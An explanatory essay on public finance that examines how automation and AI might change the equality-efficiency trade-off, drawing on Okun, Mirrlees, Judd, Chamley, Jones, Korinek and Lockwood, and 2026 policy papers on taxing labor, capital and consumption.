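# Taxes, incentives and inequality when automation raises output

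## How taxes, incentives and income shares fit together

Redistribution is the use of taxes and public spending to move income from better-off people to worse-off ones. Economists have usually described it as a trade-off between equality and efficiency. It makes incomes more equal, but the taxes, and sometimes the payments, lead people to work, save or invest less, so there is less income to share. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software, including AI, complicates this trade-off. Economists' main objection to taxes has been that they reduce work, but automation can raise output while reducing the human work needed to produce it.

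The best-known image of the trade-off is the leaky bucket, from *Equality and Efficiency* (1975) by Arthur Okun, a macroeconomist who had chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers. Okun compared the richest 5 percent of American families, whose after-tax incomes averaged $45,000 in 1974, with the poorest 20 percent, who averaged about $5,000. There are four poor families for every rich one, so an extra $4,000 tax on each rich family should pay for a $1,000 grant to each poor one. But the government has to carry the money in a bucket with a hole in it. If 10 percent leaks out, each poor family gets $900. If 99 percent leaks out, it gets $10. Okun asked readers how big a leak they would accept before giving up on the scheme, and told them their answer "cannot be right or wrong" (reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*).

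Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017) note in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* that Arthur Okun would accept losing up to 60 percent of a transfer from rich to poor. At that limit, a rich family gives up $4,000, four poor families get $400 each, and $2,400 is lost. Someone with this limit values a dollar in a poor family's hands at about two and a half times a dollar in the rich family's.

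Reed College's *Economics 201*, a teaching summary of Okun's book, lists his reasons why the bucket leaks when money is moved from rich to poor. Running the tax and the grant costs money. Rich and poor may both work less. High tax rates may discourage saving and investment, and people may try less hard to get rich if society comes to look down on wealth. The bucket calculation covers less than this list. Gaspar and colleagues point out that it counts only output lost at the time, and leaves out any slower growth from weaker incentives to invest, study or start firms.

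Okun thought some measures could increase both equality and efficiency. Summers (2015), in *40 Years Later*, reads him as advising governments to begin with these, such as wider access to higher education or action against monopolies, and only then to consider redistribution that reduces efficiency. Okun still ended his book by calling the conflict between equality and efficiency "inescapable."

### What a tax costs

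Of the losses that taxes can cause, economists have studied reduced work the most. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour and the marginal tax rate, the share of the next dollar earned that goes in tax, is 40 percent. The worker keeps $18 of each extra hour's pay. An hour off means giving up $18 instead of $30, so she has a reason to take more time off. Economists call this the substitution effect. The tax also leaves her with less money, and she may work longer to make up for it, which is the income effect. The two effects work in opposite directions, so economists cannot tell from theory alone whether a tax reduces work.

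Evidence from the United States suggests that the substitution effect is larger than the income effect. The Congressional Budget Office reached that conclusion in a review of research on labor supply. In a discussion of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, gave an example in which lower marginal rates would raise earnings by 0.80 percent and higher after-tax income would lower them by 0.25 percent, for a net gain of 0.55 percent.

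Transfers, meaning money the state pays to people without receiving work or goods in return, also have income and substitution effects. A grant makes a poor family better off, so its members may choose to work a little less. If the grant also shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar the family earns, it acts as a marginal tax rate of 50 percent, even if the family owes no income tax. When a government taxes one group to pay another, the income effects work in opposite directions, since the payers have a reason to work more and the recipients a reason to work less. The substitution effects all encourage less work, so estimates of the efficiency loss from taxation are based on them.

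An elasticity measures the size of a response as the percentage change in one thing when another changes by one percent. If hours worked have an elasticity of 0.25 with respect to take-home pay, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 2.5 percent.

Lost output overstates the harm from a tax, because people value the time they no longer spend working. Suppose the worker above values an hour at home at $20. Without the tax, she takes the job at $30. With the tax, she would keep only $18, so she stays home. Output falls by $30, but she gains time worth $20, so society is $10 worse off. That $10 is deadweight loss, the value lost because a tax changes what people do, beyond the revenue it raises.

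The usual formula adds up such hours. The hours that a 40 percent tax drives out are worth anything from $18 to $30 to the people who stop working them. The loss on each one therefore lies between nothing and $12, and averages about $6, half the tax. The number of hours lost depends on the elasticity and, again, on the tax rate. Multiplying the two gives the approximation

loss, as a share of income = ½ × elasticity × (tax rate)²

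Doubling the tax rate quadruples the economic loss, because a higher tax drives out more hours of work and the additional hours lost are more valuable. With an elasticity of 0.25, a 20 percent tax causes a loss of 0.5 percent of income and a 40 percent tax causes a loss of 2 percent. Henderson (2025) gives a short algebraic proof of the same relationship for a tax on a good.

The simple approximation understates the loss at high tax rates. *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax* (Feldstein 1999) derives a version that also divides by one minus the tax rate, because it starts from an economy that already has the tax. Abolishing a 40 percent tax, for example, would raise take-home pay from 60 cents on the dollar to a full dollar, a rise of two-thirds. Under Feldstein's version, the loss is about 0.6 percent of taxable income for a 20 percent tax and 3.3 percent for a 40 percent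 tax. For a 60 percent tax, it is over 11 percent, compared with 4.5 percent under the simple approximation. Feldstein also applied the formula to taxable income instead of hours, since people can respond to a tax by taking their pay as health insurance or a nicer office.

A decision about raising taxes should depend on the loss per dollar of additional revenue. By the simple rule, the first 20 points of tax lose 2.5 cents for each dollar raised, and the next 20 points lose 7.5 cents. Both figures are somewhat low because they ignore the income that drops out of the tax base. If the elasticity were 1, the losses would be 10 cents and 30 cents. All of these are well below Okun's 60 cents, and much of the argument over redistribution is about which elasticity to use.

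### What automation does to income shares

Economists who study automation often think of production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, an approach that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. When a new technology lets machines take over some of the tasks that people did, it displaces those workers. It also makes production cheaper, so output rises, and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks may also appear. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, observe that the mechanization of the 19th and 20th centuries took over some human work but created whole new sectors and did not impoverish workers.

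The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. In an economy with an output of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, total wages are 60. Suppose automation moves tasks to machines and the labor share falls to 48 percent. If output rises to 125, total wages are still 60 and owners of capital receive the entire gain. If output rises only to 110, total wages fall to about 53, and if it rises to 140, they increase to about 67. Total wages can therefore rise while the labor share falls, as long as output grows fast enough.

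Okun's generation had little reason to worry about this because, Summers recalls, economists then took the profit share to be roughly constant, which implied that average wages would keep pace with productivity. It is not entirely clear whether labor's share has since fallen. Bastani and Waldenström measured labor's share of national income in a sample of rich countries after subtracting depreciation (the cost of replacing worn-out capital). The share was between 70 and 90 percent in 1995 and similar in 2021. It fell in the United States and seems to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Studies that don't subtract depreciation tend to show a steeper decline, because capital now wears out or goes out of date faster and replacing it absorbs more income.

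These figures stop before generative AI could have had much effect, so work on what comes next relies on scenarios. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios for the United States over 30 years. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, nobody loses work, and all incomes rise in proportion. In the harshest, it adds one point a year, but unemployment ends up 2 points higher and the share of adults in the labor force 4 points lower. Extra capital makes up for the lost workers, so output keeps growing, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution. Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

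If more income comes from returns to capital, the economic loss from taxing it depends on the kind of return. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, which is just high enough to justify an investment given its risk, from rent, which is anything above that. Suppose an investor needs 6 percent to build a data center and expects 10. A 50 percent tax on the whole return would leave 5 percent, too little for the investor to build. The same tax on only the 4 points of rent would leave 8 percent, so the investor would still build. Pay can contain rent too, as when a footballer who would play for $1 million earns $10 million. In principle, a tax on rent causes no economic loss beyond the cost of administration.

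Excess returns are hard to identify because, as Korinek and Lockwood caution, a very high return may turn out to be payment for risk. Investors may have backed twenty companies of which only one survived and made a fortune, and they might not have backed any without the prospect of that fortune.

### Where the revenue comes from now

Most tax systems in rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood summarize the standard advice from theory as raising most revenue from taxes on earnings and broad consumption, and leaving the normal return to capital untaxed. The United States relies even more on taxing earnings because it has no national value-added tax. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research institute RAND, Wenger (2026) estimates that labor taxes supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. Brookings, using 2023 data, puts the share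 at about three-quarters. An earlier RAND report, Price and Suresh's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), gives 84 percent for 2024 by counting all individual income and payroll taxes as labor taxes. That is probably too high, since individual income tax also falls on dividends, interest and capital gains. Two-thirds to three-quarters seems a fair range.

When income shifts from wages to profits, it is taxed at a lower rate, at least at first. *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (Axios, 2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Shareholders may owe more tax later, but only when they receive dividends or sell their shares, and many hold them in accounts that owe no tax. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates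 on labor. Wenger adds that AI may hit hardest lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers, who pay a lot of tax. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically for many years, and that most displaced workers will move into other jobs.

Under the deadweight loss formula, a smaller labor share reduces the loss from taxing earnings, but it reduces revenue by the same proportion, so the loss per dollar raised doesn't change. With a labor share of 60 percent and a 40 percent tax on earnings, a loss of 2 percent of labor income is 1.2 percent of national income, and revenue is 24 percent. If the labor share halves, the loss falls to 0.6 percent and revenue to 12 percent, so the loss is still 5 cents per dollar raised. At a given tax rate, the loss per dollar falls only if people's work responds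 less to tax or the money comes from somewhere other than wages.

Economists disagree about whether either will happen, and about what to do in the meantime. Some, including Bastani and Waldenström, warn that steeply progressive taxes and generous unconditional payments would weaken the incentives to work, invest and invent that the gains from automation depend on. Others expect the economic cost of redistribution to fall, because a tax that discourages work does less harm once machines produce more of the output. A third group focuses on income from capital, whose ownership is far more concentrated than earnings. They would tax its returns more heavily or give the public a stake in it, as ITEP, a US tax research group, suggests Congress could do with AI companies. Others would tax automation itself, through levies on robots, computing power or the units of text that AI models process.

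## The case that high taxes would shrink the gains from automation

Economists who warn against heavy taxes on the winners from automation point out that most of the gains do not exist yet. People have to design, finance and build the machines and find uses for them, and they do this partly for the money. If taxes take too much of that money, there will be less to share. These economists do not necessarily oppose redistribution. Bastani and Waldenström, for instance, observe that growth funds some of it automatically, because revenue rises with incomes even when tax rates stay the same. The transfers and public services this revenue funds help people on low incomes most.

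The theory behind this warning comes from separate work on earnings, capital and inventions, and parts of it have held up better than others.

### Taxing people whose ability the state cannot see

Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, imagined a government that wants to maximize total well-being and can choose any income tax. People differ in skill, meaning how much an hour of their work produces, but the government sees only what they earn. If it could see each person's skill, it could charge a fixed sum based on what that person could earn. The sum would not depend on how much the person actually worked, so it would give nobody a reason to work less.

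Suppose a clerk can earn $20 an hour and a surgeon $200. The clerk earns $800 in a 40-hour week, and the surgeon can earn the same in four hours. If she stopped there, she would look like the clerk to the tax office. If the government taxes anything she earns beyond that too heavily, she has little reason to work longer. The government has to let her keep enough of the extra money to make a full week worthwhile, and that limits how much it can raise from her to help the clerk.

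Mirrlees calculated the best tax for several imaginary economies, most of which had about as much variation in skill as real economies have in earnings. In one of them, a government that could observe each person's skill would give everyone the same consumption, 0.19 in the model's units, and let the least skilled 4.5 percent not work. A government limited to an income tax would do best by guaranteeing only 0.03 to a person who did not work. The best marginal tax rates were also surprisingly low, peaking at a fairly low income and falling steadily above it. Mirrlees wrote that he had expected his analysis to support high tax rates, but that it "has not done so."

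Automation could undermine some of Mirrlees's assumptions. When he repeated the calculation with skills spread much more widely, the best tax rates were high and 27 percent of people did not work. If AI multiplies what a few people can earn and cuts what many others can, his method points toward higher taxes. He also assumed that anyone who wants a job can find one, and he did not want governments to apply his results on work to economies where that is false. When jobs are short, he suggested, the guaranteed income should perhaps be high enough that the number of people who choose not to work matches the shortage. He also had doubts about his results for the most skilled, because many of them enjoy their work and might not work much less if they kept less of their pay.

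### Why a tax on saving compounds

Mirrlees left saving out. For many years, the best-known view was that a government should eventually stop taxing income from savings and investments. Judd (1985), in *Redistributive taxation in a simple perfect foresight model*, and Chamley (1986), in *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives*, reached this conclusion in different settings.

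*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) sets out both models. In Judd's, workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists do no work and live on the return from capital. The government taxes that return and gives the money to the workers. Judd concluded that even a government that cares only about the workers should let the tax fall to zero in the long run.

Capitalists keep adding to their savings only while the after-tax return compensates them for putting off spending. Suppose they need 5 percent. Without a tax, they add machines until the next one would earn only 5 percent. With a 30 percent tax on the return, they stop at 7.1 percent, which leaves 5 percent after tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 5 and 7.1 percent. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages. The capitalists own less but still get 5 percent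 on it, so workers bear much of the burden of a tax meant to help them.

Chamley came to the same conclusion for an economy in which everyone can save and the government can borrow. Under his plan, the government first taxes capital income at the highest rate allowed, possibly for many years, and then stops taxing it.

Compounding makes the long-run cost of taxing investment returns look worse. A dollar that earns 5 percent a year grows to $7.04 in 40 years. If the government takes 30 percent of the return every year, the dollar earns 3.5 percent and grows to $3.96, which is 44 percent less. A single 30 percent tax on the whole gain at the end would reduce the final balance by 26 percent. The yearly tax takes more because the saver also loses the returns each tax payment would have earned.

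The loss therefore grows the longer the saver waits, from 13 percent after 10 years to 25 percent after 20. A tax on the return to savings works like a sales tax on future spending that rises each year and reaches 78 percent by year 40. Judd made this comparison in a later paper. It counts against the tax because economists generally advise governments not to tax some kinds of spending far more heavily than others.

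Automation may raise the return on capital, and the tax's effect grows with the return. At a return of 20 percent a year, a dollar grows to $1,470 after 40 years without tax and $189 with the same 30 percent tax, a loss of 87 percent. Someone who expects AI to bring very fast growth might conclude that even moderate taxes on capital would be ruinous.

That goes too far, because the saver in this example still earns 14 percent a year after tax, almost three times what the untaxed saver earns at a 5 percent return, so she has a strong reason to keep saving. By Judd's own reasoning, a 20 percent return would not last. Capitalists who need only 5 percent would keep adding machines until the return fell, unless technology improved fast enough to keep it up. Part of such a high return would probably be rent, which a government can tax without discouraging investment.

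### The dispute over the zero tax

Straub and Werning showed that the original models do not imply a zero tax. Judd had assumed that the economy settles into a steady state in which everyone still consumes something. Whether it does depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when the return on saving changes. If this elasticity is below one, which Straub and Werning say economists widely consider more realistic, capitalists who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future income. The extra saving pays for more machines and raises wages in the meantime, so a government that cares only about workers does best by promising tax rates that keep rising.

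If the elasticity is exactly one, the tax in their numerical example settles at 5 percent of wealth a year, about half of the return. If it is above one, the tax falls to zero, but this takes centuries when the elasticity is only slightly above one.

None of this is practical advice to tax capital ever more heavily. When the elasticity is below one and nothing limits the tax rate, the tax in the example rises toward 85 percent of wealth a year. Capital almost disappears, and the workers' consumption falls toward zero. The plan is still the best one in the model because the workers gain early on and give little weight to the distant future. Sanchirico (2020) traces both the zero tax and the very high one to an oddity in the mathematics of infinity in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, and he thinks this oddity matters little for actual policy.

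Straub and Werning also answered Judd's comparison with a sales tax. The equivalent sales tax does rise without limit, but they proved that, in an economy with a fixed return on capital, the cost of keeping the capital tax for another year stays bounded relative to what the government gains by it.

Chari, Nicolini and Teles (2018), in *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited*, replied that everyone in the debate had given the government too few taxes to choose from. If it can tax only wages and capital income, a high capital tax is an indirect way to seize wealth that people have already built up. Chari and colleagues also let the government tax consumption, dividends and initial wealth, and required it to keep the promise it had made one period earlier about the value of people's wealth. With the preferences that macroeconomists usually assume, the best policy then never discourages saving. They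 found that some tax or subsidy on capital can still be right when groups of people have different preferences and the government must charge them all the same rates.

A policy that never discourages saving can still raise a lot of money from the owners of capital. They pay a consumption tax when they spend, and the dividend tax in this model works much the same way, because firms pay it only on what is left after investing. The theory therefore gives fairly good support for leaving the normal return untaxed in a country that taxes consumption broadly, but little support for low taxes on rich people in general. The United States, which has no national value-added tax, taxes consumption less broadly than most rich countries.

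### When new ideas make everyone richer

Capital is only part of what produces growth. In the theories economists now use to explain long-run growth, living standards rise mainly because of new ideas. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this to taxes on high earners in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022). In most earlier work, a top earner who works less because of a tax loses income herself but has little effect on anyone else's. Jones argues that inventors and entrepreneurs affect other people's incomes too. Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, so when inventors produce fewer ideas, everyone's income is lower.

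Governments could subsidize research while taxing top incomes heavily, but Jones argues that much innovation happens outside formal research, in new businesses and better ways of running old ones. Walmart, for example, reported no research spending in its 2018 filings. He thinks much of the reward for this kind of work is the chance of a very high income.

His main result depends on two numbers. One is how much effort responds to tax. Drawing on studies of top earners and inventors, he assumes in his central case that a 1 percent rise in the share of income they keep raises their effort by 0.2 percent. The other is the importance of ideas, which he calls gamma and usually sets at one-half, so that a 1 percent increase in ideas raises output by half a percent.

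Suppose the top tax rate then goes up from 50 to 75 percent. Inventors keep half as much of each extra dollar, so their effort falls by about 13 percent and, in the long run, output falls by about 7 percent. The top rate applies to about a tenth of national income, so the increase brings in revenue equal to 2.5 percent of national income before people respond. If the government gave all of that revenue to the poorer half of the population, Jones calculates, their incomes would rise by 5 percent from the transfer and fall by 7 percent from the slower flow of ideas.

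The 5 percent figure is based on the poorer half earning half of all income, because every worker in the model earns much the same. If they earned only a fifth, the same money would add 12.5 percent to their incomes, and they would be better off overall. Jones's example therefore shows that taxing inventors can hurt an average worker, but it is much less convincing evidence that it would hurt poor people.

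The best top rate varies enormously with the importance of ideas. These are Jones's results for his central estimate of how effort responds:

| Importance of ideas (gamma) | Top rate that raises the most revenue | Top rate that is best for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 76% |
| 1/8 | 84% | 57% |
| 1/4 | 77% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 9% |
| 1 | 45% | −43% |

With gamma at one-half, the top tax rate that is best for workers is 50 percent if effort responds half as much as Jones assumes, and −26 percent, a subsidy to top earners, if it responds one and a half times as much. Jones bases his range for gamma on how fast incomes and the number of researchers have grown, and he acknowledges that economists have not agreed on a value. With gamma at one-quarter, the best rate for workers is 40 percent, close to the present American top rate of 37 percent.

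Jones says he wants to show that later estimates of the correct tax rate should take ideas into account, not to find that rate himself. He also raises the most obvious objection to his argument. The top American rate was 94 percent at the end of the Second World War and above 90 percent for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when the economy grew about as fast as it ever has. Growth slowed in later decades although the top rate had come down. He suggests that heavy public spending on basic research may have offset the high taxes, but he leaves the question open. In her *Discussion of Chad Jones*, Stantcheva (2019) agreed that the effects on growth could be important and listed the conditions his argument needs, including that subsidies cannot reach the innovation directly.

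### If machines do the research

Jones's effect works entirely through human effort, so it should weaken as machines take over research. If machines did half of the research, and the number of machines did not depend on the top rate of income tax, ideas would respond half as much to what inventors do. In Jones's formula, this is the same as cutting gamma from one-half to one-quarter, which raises the best top rate for workers from 9 to 40 percent. If machines did three-quarters of the research, the best rate would be 57 percent. This is only a rough calculation, since it leaves the rest of his model unchanged. It could also be wrong if a few exceptional people direct the machines and their effort comes to matter more.

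Ideas would still spill over, though, because a machine's discovery benefits other people just as much as a person's. The number of discoveries would depend on how much firms spend on computing, which in turn depends on the profits they expect. The argument against taxing inventors would then apply to taxing research capital. Jones left capital income out of his model, but he suggests that economists could build his mechanism into the study of capital taxes. If a tax discouraged investment in research machines, society would lose more than the owners' returns. But spending on computing appears in a company's accounts, so a government could subsidize it much more easily than it can reward an entrepreneur for working late, which would weaken Jones's reason for using low taxes to encourage innovation.

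### The argument against AI taxes in 2026

Critics of new taxes on AI draw on much of this reasoning. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) criticizes proposals to tax computing power, robots and capital income. His first objection is that a computing tax would fall on chips, electricity and data centers, which firms use to make other things. Firms would pass the cost on to their customers, many of which are also firms, so final products would carry a hidden tax that depended on how many stages of production they had gone through.

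Michel also expects workers to bear much of the cost of taxes on capital, because lower investment reduces wages, as in Judd's model. He cites a review that suggests 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That looks roughly ten times too high, since the standard textbook model, with capital earning a third of national income, gives about a third of 1 percent. His argument also depends on new machines making workers more productive, as he believes AI still does. If machines mainly took over workers' tasks, adding more machines could lower wages, and a tax that slowed their adoption might not hurt workers at all.

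He quotes the economist Brian Albrecht, who argues that the things people fear about AI also make investment in it more sensitive to tax. People worry that AI can easily replace workers, that its owners can move it anywhere and that it may help to build more of itself. The more these fears come true, the more investment a tax on AI would drive away.

Michel doubts that the tax would raise much, either. By one optimistic forecast, AI spending will total $1.4 trillion next year. He notes that even a 100 percent tax on that spending would not cover the federal deficit, assuming nobody changed their behavior. This is a good reason not to expect a tax on computing to pay for a large income support program, but it is less relevant to taxes on the profits that AI might bring to the rest of the economy.

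Michel also disputes the common claim that the American tax system favors machines over workers. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimate the effective tax rate at about 25 percent for labor and only about 5 percent for equipment and software. Michel replies that corporate profits can face a combined top federal rate of about 40 percent, close to the top rate on wages, because they are taxed first at the company and again through its shareholders. He adds that since 2025 firms can deduct the full cost of equipment and research immediately, just as they deduct wages.

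This deduction makes the 40 percent figure less relevant to decisions about automation. A company that spends $100 on chips and deducts it at the 21 percent corporate rate saves $21 in tax, so the chips cost it $79. It later keeps 79 percent of what they earn, so its percentage return is the same as it would be without a corporate tax. Only the tax on shareholders still discourages the purchase. Corporate tax therefore falls mostly on rent. If Congress kept the immediate deduction, it could raise the corporate rate and collect more from very profitable AI companies without discouraging them from buying more chips.

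Michel accepts the principle behind this. He thinks an ideal tax would exempt the normal return and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages. He opposes a new tax because he believes existing taxes already capture the large profits that AI might bring. So he disagrees less with people who want to tax AI's profits than his title suggests.

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* argues more broadly against shifting taxes toward capital, on the grounds that this would weaken investment in data centers and advanced equipment while China is investing heavily in both. The theory mostly leaves out this kind of international competition. Mirrlees assumed that nobody could emigrate, though he said he would have preferred not to, and Jones models a closed economy. If companies and their most talented staff can leave, a country's taxes may drive away income that they would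 still have earned there if they had been unable to leave.

ITIF also worries that a higher profits tax would reduce research budgets. American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and pay for much of it from their own earnings. A higher tax would leave them with less cash, even if the immediate deduction kept each project as worthwhile as before. That would matter most to young companies that cannot easily borrow, and much less to the large companies building most of the data centers.

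## The case that taxation costs less as work matters less

If machines did nearly all the work, someone who cut her hours would barely change total output, and a government might be able to redistribute far more while losing much less output. Korinek and Lockwood develop this argument in detail, asking how governments should tax if AI could do essentially all the work that people now do for pay. They say many experts, though not all, expect large losses of work.

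Under Korinek and Lockwood's assumptions, taxation would cost less because governments would move to taxing spending, and those taxes would fall more and more on wealth that people already own. Taxing wages would still be a costly way to fund a government.

### Tax advice for an economy that runs on work

Korinek and Lockwood begin with the standard advice that governments should tax earnings and broad consumption, leave the normal return to capital untaxed, tax most goods at the same rate, and redistribute more when wages are more unequal.

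Much of this advice relies on a theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976. Suppose a government wants more money from high earners and considers a tax on yachts. A surgeon who works long hours partly to afford a yacht would have less reason to work, just as she would under a higher income tax. The yacht tax would also push her toward a boat she likes less. The government could instead collect the same amount by taxing her earnings and let her buy the boat she wants. Atkinson and Stiglitz proved that, as long as people's preferences among goods do not depend on how much they work, a progressive tax on earnings can achieve the same revenue and redistribution as a luxury tax with less economic loss.

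The same reasoning applies to saving. A tax on the normal return works like a sales tax on later spending, so the theorem counts against it as it does against a luxury tax.

Atkinson and Stiglitz assumed that people differ only in how much they can earn. If so, anyone who is rich became rich by earning, and a tax on earnings can reach everyone who is well off. The assumption fits less well when many people are rich because of what they own, and automation may make that more common.

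### How much a tax on wages can raise

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people differ both in skill and in the wealth they start with, and the government pays everyone the same transfer. Capital and labor each receive a fixed share of output. If capital's share is a, and e is the elasticity of work with respect to take-home pay, then

tax rate that raises the most revenue = 1 / (1 + e(1 − a))

most revenue, as a share of output = (1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

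The table works these out for an elasticity of 0.5.

| Capital's share of income | Labor's share | Rate that raises the most | Most revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 9.5% |

The tax rate can rise while revenue collapses. The rate rises because higher hourly wages offset part of the loss when people work less. If the number of machines stays the same, each remaining hour is worked with more machinery and earns more. With capital's share of income at one-third, a 10 percent cut in hours reduces total wages by about 7 percent. With capital's share at 0.9, it reduces them by only 1 percent, so the government loses little by taxing more heavily.

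This cushion depends on the number of machines staying the same, as Korinek and Lockwood assume here. In the long run, owners would probably buy fewer machines if there were fewer people to use them. If they cut back in proportion, wages would not rise, and the tax rate that raises the most revenue would be 67 percent whatever labor's share was. Revenue would then fall even faster as labor's share shrank, to under 7 percent of output when that share is a tenth.

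American governments together collect about a quarter of national output in tax. If nobody changed their hours, raising that much from wages would take a 37.5 percent tax with labor's share of output at two-thirds, and an 83 percent tax with labor's share at 30 percent. Funding the same government from wages therefore becomes more damaging as labor's share falls, and by the formula in the table, no wage tax could raise enough once the share fell below about 29 percent.

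Revenue could still grow in dollars, because AI that takes over this much work would probably also greatly increase output. Output would have to grow more than fivefold between the first and last rows of the table to keep the maximum revenue the same.

### What a tax on spending falls on

People pay for what they buy with wages or with wealth they already have. Korinek and Lockwood use this to show that a constant tax on consumption is the same as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth.

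Under a 25 percent consumption tax, added to the price at the till, someone who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods and pay $20 in tax. A 20 percent tax on her wages would leave her in the same position. Someone who has $100 in savings when the consumption tax begins can also buy only $80 worth of goods, the same as if the government had imposed a one-time 20 percent levy on her savings.

Suppose a saver has $100 and earns 5 percent by waiting a year to spend it. Under a consumption tax that takes 20 percent of what she spends, her $105 buys $84 of goods. Under a one-time 20 percent levy on her savings, the remaining $80 grows to $84. Either way, waiting gets her 5 percent more goods, just as it would with no tax. Both taxes make her poorer but, unlike a yearly tax on the return, do not change her reward for saving. This is why Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government that taxes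 capital income could always do better by replacing that tax with a consumption tax and adjusting the tax on wages.

The consumption tax still discourages work, because it reduces what an hour's pay will buy. But the part that falls on existing wealth discourages nothing, because that saving has already been done. The larger that part is, the smaller the deadweight loss per dollar of revenue. By the simple rule for deadweight loss, with an elasticity of 0.5, the 25 percent consumption tax loses 3.3 cents for each dollar raised if people get two-thirds of what they spend from work, and half a cent if they get only a tenth of it from work.

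A government could tax existing wealth without taxing work more heavily by combining a high consumption tax with a wage subsidy. With a 100 percent consumption tax and a 40 percent subsidy, a worker who earns $100 receives $140, which buys $70 worth of goods, the same as under a 30 percent wage tax. Someone with $100 of savings can buy only $50 worth. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government should keep raising the consumption tax until people who started out wealthier are no longer better off on average. If most inequality comes from starting wealth, the best consumption tax rate can be infinite, with wage subsidies rising to match. Korinek and Lockwood caution that this result shows which direction to move taxes, not what rate to set.

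### While people still work

The transition from today's economy to one without paid work could take decades. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) modeled an economy in this transition, using American data. The model has skilled workers, unskilled workers and a 1 percent who own the capital. Robots and AI take over unskilled work. Nakatani and Miyamoto made these machines 50 percent more productive, then looked for the best rate of each tax, changing one tax at a time and giving any extra revenue to unskilled workers.

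| Tax | Current rate | Best rate after automation | Gain in well-being, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 5.5% | 66.8% | 9.19% |
| Wages of unskilled workers | 18.4% | 14.3% | 0.27% |
| Income from capital | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| Robots and AI | 0% | 0% | none |

The best consumption tax is 40 percent of what the shopper pays. It does far more good than any other tax in the model, but it also reduces output by 20.5 percent because people work less. At the higher rate, an hour's pay buys 37 percent less than it does now, and with the elasticity of 0.5 that Nakatani and Miyamoto use, people work about 20 percent less. This large loss of output occurs in an economy where workers still earn most of the income.

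The tax is still beneficial overall in the model because the total adds up each group's percentage gain or loss, weighted by the group's size. Owners of capital are 1 percent of the population, so if they lost half of their consumption, the total would fall by only half a percentage point. Unskilled workers are more than half the population, and the transfer supplies 57.5 percent of their income. Someone who cared less about equality would choose a lower tax rate.

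Automation itself explains little of the result. In the same model, the best consumption tax before the machines improve is already 63 percent.

In an April 2026 version, Nakatani and Miyamoto gave nearly the opposite advice. They put the best consumption tax at 3.8 percent, below the actual rate of 5.3 percent, and favored raising the tax only if machines could replace unskilled workers very easily. In the July revision, they put the best rate at 66.8 percent but warn that this is not a literal recommendation. An estimate that changed this much in a few months is a poor guide to what the tax should be. In both versions, the best consumption tax is higher when machines can replace unskilled workers more easily.

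These models use a single rate for each tax, although real income tax rates rise with income. Korinek and Lockwood doubt that more elaborate schedules would change their conclusions much. *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) focuses on labor taxes and concludes that automation calls for making them more progressive. This fits Mirrlees's finding that the best tax rates are high when skills vary widely. The paper's conclusion suggests that a government would have reason to change its income tax schedule long before wages became too small to tax.

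Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, point out that Kleven and Zidar's framework leaves out public services such as schools and hospitals. Bastani and colleagues include them in their model of the European Union. Their main scenario assumes that public services grow as fast as people want them to. In this scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, but government deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of output at unchanged tax rates. Most of the increase in deficits comes from income moving from wages to capital, which European countries tax less.

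### An economy without paid work

In the extreme case where capital produces everything and labor's share of income is zero, Korinek and Lockwood find that a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal at almost no cost.

Suppose one person owns all the machines and another owns none, and the machines produce 100 units of goods for them to consume after the owner has reinvested what she wants to. The government taxes consumption and splits the revenue equally between them. With a 100 percent tax, the person without machines gets 25 units. With a 900 percent tax, which makes a $10 meal cost $100, he gets 45. As the rate rises further, the amount he gets approaches 50. The tax cannot discourage work because nobody works. It does not discourage saving either, because the owner earns the same percentage return on her savings as before.

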